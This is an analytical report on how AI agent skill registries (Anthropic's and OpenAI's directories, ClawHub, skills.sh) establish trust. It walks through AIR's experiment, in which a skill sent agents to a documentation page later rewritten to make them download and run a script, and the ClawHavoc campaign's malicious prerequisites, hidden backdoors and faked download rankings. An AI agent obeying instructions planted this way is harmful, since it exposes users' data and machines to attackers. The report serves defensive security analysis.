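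Anthropic takes plugins from GitHub and checks that the submitter can write to the repository, which shows control of an account. Anthropic says it scans every version, which then passes, fails or waits for a human reviewer to read it. By default, a reviewer also publishes each version that passes, but Anthropic doesn't say the reviewer reads those versions.

Anthropic calls its standard check of plugins in the directory "basic automated review". Plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge get an additional review for quality and safety. Anthropic acknowledges limits to what it can review and tells users to install plugins only from "developers you trust". Users who don't know a developer therefore can't rely on the listing alone.

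OpenAI does more to establish who the publisher is. Its *Plugin guidelines* require every submission to come from a verified person or organisation. According to *Submit plugins*, reviewers compare that identity with the name, website, support contact and legal terms in the listing. The directory displays the verified name, so users can rely on OpenAI's check to learn who the publisher is. OpenAI also scans skills for security risks, such as requests for unnecessary access. When a publisher changes a skill, *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a new package, which goes through its own checks.

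Judging by their instructions, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts a listing in the other's directory in place of its own approval. In its guide for publishers who already offer a Claude Code plugin, OpenAI tells them that Claude approvals "don't transfer", and it reviews every plugin itself. This is partly because the two companies' products support different components, but it also means OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a review it didn't carry out.

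### What curation costs

Curated registries exclude many plugins. Anthropic excludes those that move money, and OpenAI warns that plugins containing only skills may face extra eligibility rules, which its guidelines don't specify. Company registries can also run into scanning limits. JFrog includes 500 scans a month for accounts with up to 200 seats, and a skill that arrives after the limit stays unscanned. Nobody can install that skill if its repository requires a scan, but anyone can if the repository doesn't.

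Anthropic says it may revisit its exclusions and can permit exceptions in writing. JFrog lets customers run the scanner on their own AI accounts. According to Jones, the security company Chainguard instead takes popular community skills from the open registries, reviews each against a set of rules and publishes a hardened version. This widens the choice, but users rely on Chainguard for the changes, as they would on the editor of any other edited skill.

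Review also takes time. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, which covers plugins that connect to an outside server, gives no estimate of how long a review takes and rules out requests to speed one up. The delay can be a security problem. In Anthropic's directory, users keep getting the last published version while a new one waits for review, even if the new one fixes a vulnerability.

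Curators try to reduce delay mainly through automation. Anthropic can publish later versions of a plugin automatically once they pass the scan, and it accepts private repositories so that review can start before release. OpenAI shows developers the automated findings before they submit, which should prevent some rejections. Automatic publication is faster because no person has to act on each version, but it leaves users of those versions relying on the scanner alone.

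The remaining drawback is dependence on a single gatekeeper. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", and only Google can create a publisher in Agent Registry. A publisher can contest a decision once through Anthropic's portal, or appeal to OpenAI by replying to its rejection email. But the appeal goes back to the company that made the decision, and it doesn't help users whose agents depend on the skill in the meantime.

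JFrog argues that companies should avoid the agent makers' marketplaces because a company that switches agents would have to rebuild its catalogue and approvals. The argument has some force, but JFrog sells the alternative, and a customer who follows its advice depends on JFrog instead. Whichever registry a company uses, it can keep the outside publisher's original folder, signature file and root certificate. If it later changes registries, it can use these to verify who released the skill without relying on the old registry, although it will have to redo the approvals.

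## The landing-page skill of June 2026: a respected collection vouches for a stranger

Users get many skills from outside company registries and agent makers' directories, including from collections that programmers keep on GitHub. Anyone can propose an addition to these collections, and the maintainer decides whether to accept it. In the spring of 2026, a security firm called AIR wrote a skill and got it into one of them to test the signs people use to judge whether a skill is safe. It published the results on 22 June.

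AIR has a commercial interest in the experiment's findings. In its launch announcement that September, AIR (2026) offered companies a firewall for AI agents and a marketplace of add-ons that it has vetted. Its report on the experiment ends with a pitch for the marketplace, as The Hacker News pointed out. The experiment may still be sound, but AIR is the only source for the most striking figures.

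### From a pull request to an Instagram ad

The skill, brand-landingpage, has an agent interview the user about a product and then build a web page for it with Stitch, a Google design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the experiment took less than an hour to prepare. Hoppe read the skill and found it competently made, with clear phases, reference files and no harmful code.

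The agent needed a software kit to control Stitch. In place of setup steps, the skill contained the address of a documentation page and instructions to rely on that page, install whatever was missing and spare the user the details. The address had Stitch's name in it but belonged to AIR, not Google.

AIR then opened a pull request to wshobson/agents, a collection with around 36,000 GitHub stars and 156 skills. The maintainer merged it after a few days, presumably by 2 May, when skills.sh first recorded the skill. AIR next ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to open a skill's files before installing it.

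At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to instruct agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR counted about 26,000 agents from these messages, some of them on corporate accounts.

### What outsiders could check

The collection is public, and in September Hoppe examined the pull request, its review and the skill's files. Hoppe found that the skill was there and that the address it gave for Stitch's documentation wasn't Google's. But the repository doesn't record what the page at that address contained in any given week, or which agents followed it. AIR is the only source for the change to the page. The Hacker News also treats three of AIR's claims as unconfirmed: the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts, and the firm's statement that it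 could have taken full control of every agent.

Installation counts give a rough idea of the scale. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) showed 39,900 installations in early November. Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) gives 30,624, though this catalogue may have copied an earlier figure from skills.sh. Neither count measures how many agents ran the script. If skills.sh had recorded every installation, AIR's figure would mean that about 65% of the installations made by November had already led an agent to run the script by June. That seems high for a tool that many people would install and forget. But a copy of the collection's front page, GitHub's *Agentic Plugin Marketplace*, gives Claude Code users a different installation command, which skills.sh may not count. AIR's number is therefore possible, but the public counts can't confirm it.

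AIR also says that every scanner it tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones that skills.sh uses. Some verdicts are public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit on skills.sh, rated the merged skill "safe" on 2 May while noting that it had the agent install outside software. Nine days earlier, Gen Agent Trust Hub had passed a skill of the same name under another account. That earlier audit cites the documentation address and describes the domain as the vendor's own, so the scanned text included the wrong address and the scanner misjudged it.

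AIR's claim may have an exception. On 19 April the registry ClawHub scanned a very similar skill, and ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) records the verdict "suspicious", with medium confidence. One reason was that the skill had the agent install the Stitch kit, although the registry entry named no source for the kit. ClawHub advised users to verify the source first, which would have been the right advice for AIR's skill too. Implexa's *brand-landingpage*, which has the same name as AIR's skill, reproduces the opening of the file behind ClawHub's entry. But someone other than AIR may have uploaded that file, and ClawHub's scanner isn't among those that The Hacker News names in AIR's test.

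Evidence for the method also comes from outside AIR's report. Three weeks before the report, the security firm Trail of Bits had got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Real attackers had also spent months submitting clean skills and keeping the harmful part on a site, from which agents fetch it during installation.

### How a stranger's skill came to have 36,000 stars

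GitHub users can star a whole repository with one click to show interest or approval. When AIR arrived, about 36,000 accounts had already starred wshobson/agents, presumably because they liked the agents, commands and skills in it. At best, their stars are evidence of functional trust, meaning that many people had tried the collection's work and thought well of it.

The star count on a skill's skills.sh page is the total for the whole repository, not for that skill. In November, the page for brand-landingpage showed 42,300 stars, and it would have shown the same number if nobody had ever used the skill.

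When the maintainer merged the pull request, users began to depend on a different ability, the maintainer's judgment of other people's contributions. This is referral trust, and stars are weak evidence for it because few of the people who starred the collection would have known how the maintainer reviews a stranger's proposal, or whether anyone reads the files.

awesomeskills.dev's *brand-landingpage* also omits the name of the person who wrote the skill and knew what the documentation page was for. It lists the skill under "wshobson", the account that owns the collection. This is correct in a narrow sense, because the maintainer released the file by merging it. But an installer who checked who published the skill would have found an account with thousands of satisfied users instead of the author.

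Trust then passed from the skill to the web page it linked to. The maintainer who accepted the skill, and everyone who installed it, also accepted whatever the page might contain from then on. People who relied on the collection's reputation for past work were now relying on text that AIR hadn't written yet. A reviewer who followed the link in the spring could have found Google's genuine documentation and been satisfied.

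A more thorough quality review probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. The collection's front page describes a tool that examines a skill's structure, has language models grade it, and simulates 50 to 100 runs. These checks measure how well a skill is built, and AIR had built this one well. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, an automated review on another registry, scored it 94% for quality. The review gave full marks for how directly an agent could act on the instructions and considered the skill's reliance on outside documentation justified. Documentation for a new product changes often, so an honest author might well have written the same thing.

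Criminals have borrowed reputation in a similar way. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports on FakeGit, a campaign with roughly 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. Public AI registries had more than 600 listings for these repositories, and some copied the attackers' introductory page, including the download link. One repository imitated a project with more than 67,000 stars but had only 63 itself, so a user could have spotted the copy by comparing the two. That comparison wouldn't have exposed AIR's skill, because it was in the real collection and its page showed the collection's real star count.

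### Why a signature and a pinned version would both have passed

Suppose the maintainer had signed every skill in the collection, as NVIDIA does, and each user had pinned the approved version. Signing and pinning would cover SKILL.md, including the address of the documentation page, but not the page itself, which is on another server.

| | When the maintainer accepted the skill | After AIR changed the page |
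|---|---|---|
| Files in the folder | as reviewed | identical |
| Maintainer's signature | valid | valid |
| Pinned version | matches | matches |
| Documentation page | Google's genuine instructions | instructions to download and run a script |

A signature might even have made things worse by giving users one more mark of approval to rely on. The Hacker News recommends pinning, which protects against later changes to a listed skill's own files, but AIR never needed to change those files.

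The two checks would work if the skill included its documentation. The author could copy the setup instructions into a reference file and specify the exact version and hash of the kit to install. Any later change to the instructions would then have to go through another pull request. But the copy would go out of date, and someone would have to review an update each time Google changed the kit.

### Checking the author, and checking the link

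Checking the author's identity would have given limited protection. AIR is a real company with named founders, so it could have passed honestly, though the maintainer might have wondered why a security firm was contributing a design skill. Such a check would deter a criminal more because it makes the attack traceable, but a criminal could use someone else's identity.

Checking who owned the documentation page would have been more useful. OpenAI's reviewers already compare a publisher's verified identity with the website in its listing. Making the same comparison for the links inside a skill would have shown that a page presented as documentation for Google's product wasn't on a Google domain. A curator can also look up Stitch on Google's own site and compare the two addresses. Hoppe thinks that anyone who didn't already know Stitch's real address had no chance of noticing, which may be true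 of a marketer who has just tapped on an ad but is too pessimistic about a curator.

A ban on outside instructions would have stopped the skill most directly. Anthropic's directory policy has one, and under it a reviewer could have rejected AIR's skill on the day of submission, while the page was still harmless, without guessing what AIR planned to do. But the ban only works if someone enforces it, and the scanner that passed the skill's namesake in April had described the link as part of a standard setup procedure.

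It would also exclude a lot of honest work. AIR says it found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million total installations, that relied on untrusted outside instructions. AIR decided what to count as untrusted, and a large number helps it sell firewalls, so the true figure may be smaller. Even a fraction of that number would force a curator to reject or rewrite many useful skills. A milder rule would permit links only to domains that the product's maker controls. Users would then rely on Google for Stitch's instructions, but they already rely on Google when they run its software.

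Neither rule controls what an agent finds by searching. Island, the security firm that uncovered FakeGit, asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to look for new tools, and all three found malicious repositories without being given a link to one. A skill could leave out the address and tell the agent to search for the documentation, which would give an attacker another way to get their page to the agent.

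### Limits on the agent

The remaining safeguard is to limit which sites the agent can reach. This doesn't depend on anyone judging the skill correctly. An agent that could reach only Google's domains and an approved source of software packages couldn't have opened AIR's page or sent AIR an email address. A company can set such limits for all its staff, and the limits still apply after a page changes.

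Permissions are harder to set for this skill than for many others, because it has legitimate reasons to install software, write files and use a key to the user's Stitch account. An attacker who stayed within those permissions could still have done harm, for instance by damaging the user's files. Asking the user to approve each installation protects even less. The skill can't do its main work until Stitch is connected, and a designer who wants a web page will probably agree to whatever seems necessary.

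Island advises companies to try new skills in an isolated environment first. That would catch a skill that is harmful from the start, but AIR's skill would have behaved well in any test done before the page changed. Repeating the test would help only if the company happened to do it after the change and before its staff next used the skill.

AIR's answer is to inspect material as it reaches the agent. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company's firewall evaluates skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and supply-chain risks. Inspection at that point addresses the weakness in the experiment, because the firewall could check the page the agent actually receives. It still has to recognise a harmful instruction, and the announcement gives no figures for how often it does.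 Customers who buy from AIR's marketplace instead are again relying on referral trust, because they depend on AIR's vetting of other people's add-ons.

### Still listed in December

The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* covered the experiment the day after AIR's report. Neither it nor The Hacker News includes a response from the maintainer, Cisco, NVIDIA or the makers of the scanners on skills.sh.

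The skill was still in the collection when Hoppe found it on 23 September, three months after AIR had publicly explained its purpose. skills.sh still listed it in early November, and Tessl still did in early December, showing a "Passed" result from the security company Snyk with no findings. The file itself contains nothing harmful, so the maintainer may see no reason to delete it. But as long as the skill points to that address, whoever owns the domain controls what agents read there. For now the owner is presumably AIR, but if the firm lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain.

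## ClawHub in early 2026: publishing from new accounts

In early 2026, anyone publishing a skill on ClawHub, the official registry for OpenClaw, could do so without approval, whereas AIR needed a maintainer to accept its landing-page skill. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, created by Peter Steinberger, that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram. People connect it to their email, calendars and files, so a harmful skill can reach a lot of private data.

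ClawHub's one admission rule was that a publisher's GitHub account had to be at least a week old, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone with an email address can open a GitHub account without proving their name, so users could learn almost nothing from the rule about who was behind a skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) also found no evidence that any security tool was scanning the skills on the registry.

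### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company. The account aslaep123 uploaded it as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. OpenSourceMalware counts 28 malicious skills in a first wave that lasted until 29 January, and 386 in a second wave from 31 January to 2 February.

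The researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw bot audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub (Koi, *ClawHavoc*, 2026). They found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov validated every finding. They attributed 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign, which the security firm Koi named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February.

The skills in that campaign mostly relied on persuading users to install malware. Their documentation looked professional and often ran to 500 lines or more, but a "Prerequisites" section told users to install a helper program first. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive from GitHub, and the password kept virus scanners from looking inside. Mac users were told to paste a command into the Terminal that fetched Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and server login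 keys.

The attackers chose names that people would search for or mistype, such as youtube-summarize, solana-wallet-tracker and clawhubb. They also uploaded the same skill many times. The most active account, hightower6eu, published 28 copies of auto-updater that differed only in the random ending of their names, as in auto-updater-161ks.

A few skills used other methods. The better-polymarket skill searched Polymarket as advertised, but each search also ran a line of code that gave the attacker control of the machine. That line was hidden among hundreds of lines of working code. A weather tool called rankaj sent an outside address the user's OpenClaw settings file, which can contain keys to paid AI services.

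Reading the skills would have exposed most of the malicious ones. OpenSourceMalware found its first harmful instruction within minutes, and many were in plain text in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md. Steinberger added a button for reporting skills in response, and by 3 February the project's community said it had removed the malicious skills it knew about. Two days later, Antiy CERT found that 60 packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. The number of victims is unknown, because people may have downloaded a skill without following its instructions.

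### Why the counts differ

Published totals for the campaign range from a few hundred to more than a thousand. The researchers counted on different days, and they didn't all count the same thing.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | about 1 February | all 2,857 skills then listed | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | skills from the second wave | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | packages anywhere in ClawHub's history | 1,184 |
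| Koi | 16 February | a registry of over 10,700 skills | 824 |

Koi's first figure, about 12% of the catalogue, is the best estimate of the share of skills that were malicious when a user browsed ClawHub at the start of February. Antiy CERT's figure is higher, apparently mainly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. By mid-February Koi had found more than twice as many malicious skills as before, but the registry had nearly quadrupled in size, so the malicious share fell below 8%.

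Estimates of how many skills were malicious also depend on the definition of "malicious". *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, used a standard list of security risks for language models and judged only 49, or about 2%, likely to be malicious. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a much higher estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the registry's first weeks carried malicious code. These audits probably also covered different sets of skills, since the catalogue was changing daily.

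Sources also differ on how many skills hightower6eu published. OpenSourceMalware attributes 354 to the account. Antiy CERT gives the same number for 31 January alone, but 677 for the account's whole history. OpenSourceMalware also reports that ClawHub had deleted the account. If that happened by 3 February, when OpenSourceMalware last updated its report, the other 323 packages had probably been uploaded by then. Antiy CERT doesn't break them down by date.

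The 1,184 packages on Antiy CERT's list came from only 12 accounts, and the top two uploaded 90% of them. The accounts may belong to fewer than 12 people. OpenSourceMalware linked two of them, zaycv and aslaep123, because zaycv's skills downloaded their malware from aslaep123's GitHub account. The second-largest account on the list, sakaen736jih, isn't among the seven that OpenSourceMalware named two days earlier. OpenSourceMalware may have missed it, or somebody may have switched to it while ClawHub was removing the other skills.

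### What an unknown account adds

Suppose a user found a skill by hightower6eu on 31 January, liked the description and recommended it to a colleague. The colleague could rely on her reading of the files if she had read them. But if she had only seen the publisher's name, her recommendation gave the colleague no reason to trust the skill, because the user didn't know who hightower6eu was, whether the account had ever published anything good, or what its owner would lose if the skill turned out to be harmful.

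The customer who recommended Alder's invoice-reader could at least pass on her experience of a firm with a business to protect. A week-old account may belong to a careful programmer, but it doesn't yet have a track record that would help others distinguish her from a thief.

ClawHub's listing gave no basis for referral trust either, because the registry had checked only the age of the account.

### One party with many identities

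In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur explained why counting accounts is a poor substitute for knowing who is behind them. The name comes from a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur considered a network where participants know each other only through the messages they send, and no central authority certifies who they are. He asked whether a participant could tell if two identities belonged to different parties.

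One approach is to give every identity a task that uses up some resource, such as a hard computation, and to demand all the answers at the same moment. A party with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still pass as *ρ* identities, rounded down. If the tasks aren't simultaneous, the same machine can do them in turn and create unlimited false identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much either, because if newcomers need *q* vouchers, a party that already controls *q* identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority can keep one party from holding many identities.

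GitHub login gave ClawHub a kind of authority, but it established only that a publisher controlled an account. The one-week rule is even weaker than Douceur's computing tests, because an attacker has to divide computing power among false identities but can age them all at once. If someone opens a hundred accounts on Monday, all of them will be a week old the following Monday.

The same problem affected the new reporting button. ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports from different users, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. An attacker with four accounts could have hidden 20 legitimate skills until a moderator noticed, assuming ClawHub didn't check the reporting accounts any further.

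### What a ban costs

Deleting an account punishes its owner only if the account is hard to replace. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet repeatedly in pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can drop their name and return as a newcomer for free.

If people treat newcomers well, a cheat can exploit one partner, change names and exploit the next. Treating newcomers badly until they have behaved well for some time discourages this, because a cheat who changes names has to earn acceptance again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and show that, as long as people can change names freely, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Honest newcomers are also treated badly at first, which is the social cost in the paper's title, "The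 Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms".

Banning an account deters an attacker only if a replacement that users will accept costs more than the attacker earns from the account before the ban.

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the comparison. An attacker makes $100 a day from a malicious skill, and the registry bans his account after five days, so *G* is $500. He uses one account at a time and keeps going for a year.

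| Admission rule | What each ban costs him | Attacks in a year | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts are free and work at once | nothing | 73 | $36,500 |
| Accounts must be four weeks old; he opens one after each ban | four weeks' income, $2,800 | 11 | $5,500 |
| Accounts must be four weeks old; he opens a stock in advance | one spare account | 67 | $33,500 |
| Verified legal identity; he uses his own | the rest of the year's income, $36,000 | 1 | $500 |
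| Verified legal identity; he buys a stolen one for $300 each time | $300 | 73 | $14,600 |

When accounts are free, a ban interrupts an attacker only briefly. The four-week rule cuts a disorganised attacker's income by 85%, but one who registers a stock of accounts in advance loses only about 8%, because he waits out the four weeks once for all of them. A real attacker could also run several accounts at once, which would raise every figure except the one for an attacker using his own identity.

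If the attacker has to use his own legal identity, checking it limits him to one attack, because the registry can refuse him afterwards. It also gives the police a name. If he uses stolen identities, he still makes a profit, since each costs $300 and earns him $500. The registry could make the attack unprofitable by making its identity check harder to fool or by finding harmful skills sooner. If it banned him after two days, he would earn only $200 from each $300 identity.

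### Valid signatures on every malicious skill

ClawHub didn't require publishers to sign their skills, but a signing rule alone would hardly have slowed hightower6eu. The account's owner could have generated a key pair in seconds, signed all 677 packages with a script and published the public key, without needing a false name. Every signature check would have passed, as it did for the impostor who signed the altered Alder skill with his own key.

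Tying the signing key to a GitHub account would have shown which account signed the skill, but users could already see that. The malware was also mostly outside the skill's folder, so the signature wouldn't have covered it, just as it wouldn't have covered AIR's documentation page.

Signatures could have helped with the clean-up if the attacker had used one key for everything, because ClawHub could then have blocked every skill signed with it, including copies on other sites. But the attacker could just as easily have made a new key for each skill.

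Koi found such a signature, known as "ad-hoc", on the campaign's Mac malware, which stole passwords. Apple's system can use an ad-hoc signature to detect changes to a program, and this file was presumably intact, but the signature comes with no developer certificate and so doesn't identify the signer. The identifier inside was the random string jhzhhfomng.

### The case for open publication

The simplest argument for open publishing is that many honest authors are unknown. Someone may use a pseudonym because her employer wouldn't like her side project, because she has been harassed, or because she sees no reason to give a registry her passport to publish a simple text file. A rule that admits only known publishers excludes honest authors like her as well as malicious ones.

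In *ClawHub Security*, kai-familiar (2026), apparently writing as an AI agent about to publish its first skill, admits to frustration with the seven-day wait but accepts it as a defence after ClawHavoc. The writer also offers reasons to be trusted: a GitHub account, a cryptographic identity on the social network Nostr, public source code and ten days of public activity.

These links help users recognise kai-familiar if it publishes again, and the source code lets them judge the skill for themselves. The links don't show who runs the account, and an attacker could set up the same ones in an afternoon and then wait ten days. In Friedman and Resnick's analysis, newcomers face distrust until they build a good record, which kai-familiar has begun to do. After a year of publishing good skills, the account would have a reputation worth protecting, even if nobody ever learned who ran it.

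Friedman and Resnick also suggested a way to combine privacy with accountability. A trusted third party would verify people's identities and give each person one pseudonym per community. Cryptography would keep even the third party from knowing which pseudonym belonged to whom. Honest authors could stay anonymous, but a banned author couldn't get a second pseudonym, so a ban would have consequences. The scheme still depends on identity checks good enough to stop people from registering twice.

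The second argument is growth. ClawHub went from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 in about two weeks, or roughly 500 new ones a day. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing them all would have taken about 11 full-time staff. A volunteer project couldn't easily have provided that, so the skills would have come out more slowly or not at all. But some of the growth came from ClawHavoc, whose hundreds of near-identical auto-updaters and wallet trackers made the registry bigger without making it more useful.

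In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, OpenClaw maintainer Vincent Koc says that a good proportion of the accepted first-time contributions came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve. That is evidence for welcoming newcomers, but these contributions were to OpenClaw's own code. Maintainers worked with those newcomers before accepting anything, which nobody did on ClawHub.

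On OpenClaw's blog in April 2026, Steinberger argued that the project had quickly become safer because outsiders could see its code and report problems. ClawHavoc partly supports this, since Koi and OpenSourceMalware could find the malicious skills only because all the files were public. But a registry could let everyone read its files and still hold a newcomer's first skill for review.

That review would also burden honest authors. Steinberger reported that in one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills an automated check had wrongly flagged as suspicious. Hundreds of people had to appeal before users would see their work without a warning. The figure doesn't show how often the check was right, because attackers have less reason to appeal.

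### How the account rules changed

ClawHub kept publication open after the campaign but added controls. The first was automatic scanning, which The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported in February. ClawHub changed its account rules more gradually.

ClawHub may have slightly raised its minimum age for GitHub accounts. *Skill Publish Guide*, a user's guide on ClawHub, gives the minimum as one week, but another user's guide there quotes an error message requiring 14 days. ClawHub was still checking account ages in June 2026, when its release notes recorded a fix that ties the check to GitHub's permanent account number. GitHub lets users change their account names, so this presumably keeps someone from taking over an abandoned name and inheriting its age. Even a 14-day rule would delay an attacker with a stock of accounts only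 once, by one extra week.

Bans later covered more of a publisher's work. According to a May copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, a single upload that the basic scanner classed as malicious put the publisher under a "moderation hold", which hid all of their existing skills and made new ones start out hidden. Under such a rule, hightower6eu would have had to get all of its hundreds of skills past the scanner to avoid a hold. One false positive could also hide all of an honest author's skills until an administrator lifted the hold.

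OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now prohibits the main tactics of the campaign. Publishers may not flood the registry with near-identical skills, inflate download counts or open new accounts to get around a ban. Large catalogues are still welcome if the skills are distinct and maintained. ClawHub says it may ban repeat or severe offenders, and that in obvious cases it may do so without warning.

Enforcement became partly automatic in the second half of the year. In June, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* said only that ClawHub could ban accounts for severe abuse and that their owners could appeal. By late November, OpenClaw had added daily checks of each publisher for signs of abuse. A publisher who crosses a threshold can get an automatic warning with a deadline, and if a scan after that date finds the same signs, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a moderator.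 This process is suited to stopping a publisher who floods the registry with junk, but an attacker who profits within a few days may be finished before the deadline unless the scanner or a moderator stops him first.

Publisher verification changed least. An organisation that finds someone else using its name on ClawHub can file a claim, and OpenClaw accepts evidence such as control of a website, a GitHub organisation or a trademark. Squatters made this procedure necessary. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that people were taking scopes, the owner names at the start of package names. By September, the site menu shown on ClawHub's *RADAAR* page also had an "Official" section. Neither the moderation rules nor the acceptable-use rules mention that section or require publishers to prove a legal identity.

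A well-known company can therefore recover its name, but a banned person can still return under a new name. ClawHub prohibits this, but it can enforce the rule only when its staff or software recognise the same person behind a different GitHub account.

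## ClawHub after the clean-up: what stands in for a known publisher

Someone choosing a skill on ClawHub in mid-2026 still had little idea who had written it, because a banned publisher could come back under a new name. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, copied the registry's public listings on 22 June and counted 65,175 skills, nearly twice as many as on 20 March. Almost every listing named an owner, but only as an account.

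A user who doesn't know the publisher can look at a skill's popularity, scan results and description. Each of these is evidence of safety only if harmless skills show it more often than harmful ones, so a sign that a malicious author can produce as easily as an honest one doesn't help.

### Stars, comments and downloads

OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide for people installing skills, includes downloads and stars among the "trust signals" to review first. But Xiong and Zhang of Monash University found that 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments.

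Skills with no stars or comments showed signs of privileged access about as often as skills in the registry as a whole. The researchers searched the text of each readable skill for signs of 12 kinds of privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords, and found at least one in 84.34% of the skills with no stars or comments. The search was broad enough that a web address could count as network access, so the figure shows how many skills might do something sensitive but doesn't measure whether they do it safely.

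Downloads are more plentiful than stars but unevenly spread. Half of the skills had 515 or fewer downloads, while the most popular tenth accounted for 46.93% of all downloads. A download shows only that a person or a program fetched the files.

Downloads are also easy to fake. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill with a harmless backdoor and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, because the registry didn't check for repeated downloads by the same person. The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot* reports that the skill reached the top of the chart and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* reports that O'Reilly has since become OpenClaw's lead security adviser.

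Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes another flaw of this kind two months later, which would have let any attacker make their skill the top-ranked one on ClawHub. Agents that had to find the "best" tool for a task consulted the ranking and favoured the manipulated skill, so fake downloads led to real downloads. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it on 16 March, according to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*.

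An attacker may not need thousands of fake downloads. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled ClawHub's search with a score that adds

0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

to the measures of how well a skill's text matches the query. The logarithm makes the first few hundred downloads count most. Going from zero to 579, the average in a sample the researchers took, adds more than three times as much to the score as going from 579 to 4,000. A newcomer with a few hundred fake downloads would therefore lose little to an established skill on popularity.

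A high download count does not show that a skill is safe. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* exposed a malicious skill, omnicogg, that had more than 5,000 downloads in under three weeks, about ten times the median that Xiong and Zhang later measured. Whether or not all of those downloads were genuine, a user who trusted the skill because of the count would have installed malware.

Xiong and Zhang also found that, among all the June listings, skills with more downloads were more likely to still be in the registry on 14 July. But among the listings created by 20 March, skills with more downloads were less likely to remain. After allowing for a skill's age, an increase of one standard deviation in downloads (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with about half the odds of still being listed. A download count therefore can't serve as a fixed measure of quality, since its relationship to staying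 listed depended on which skills the researchers looked at. The result doesn't show that popular skills are dangerous, because authors can withdraw their own skills and 98.5% of the older group remained.

### Three scanners that seldom agree

Scan verdicts should be harder to fake than download counts, because the registry produces them. In February, ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that collects results from dozens of antivirus engines. The Hacker News reported at the time that ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put warnings on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

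ClawHub later gave the decision to ClawScan, its own review system, which is built on a language model. ClawScan reads the skill along with results from VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and a static analysis that searches the files for risky patterns such as exposed passwords. Users see each skill's status as Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

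Xiong and Zhang compared the results of a language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal. The three disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills for which all had a usable result. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874. A flag seldom meant that a scanner had identified malware. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

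OpenClaw and NVIDIA had found much the same three weeks earlier. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners, including SkillSpector, on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. No pair of scanners had a Cohen's kappa above 0.082, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

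The meaning of the scanners' disagreement is disputed. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute it to specialisation. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous when given to an agent. In their data, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. Among those judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. On this view, a registry needs several scanners because each would miss what another finds.

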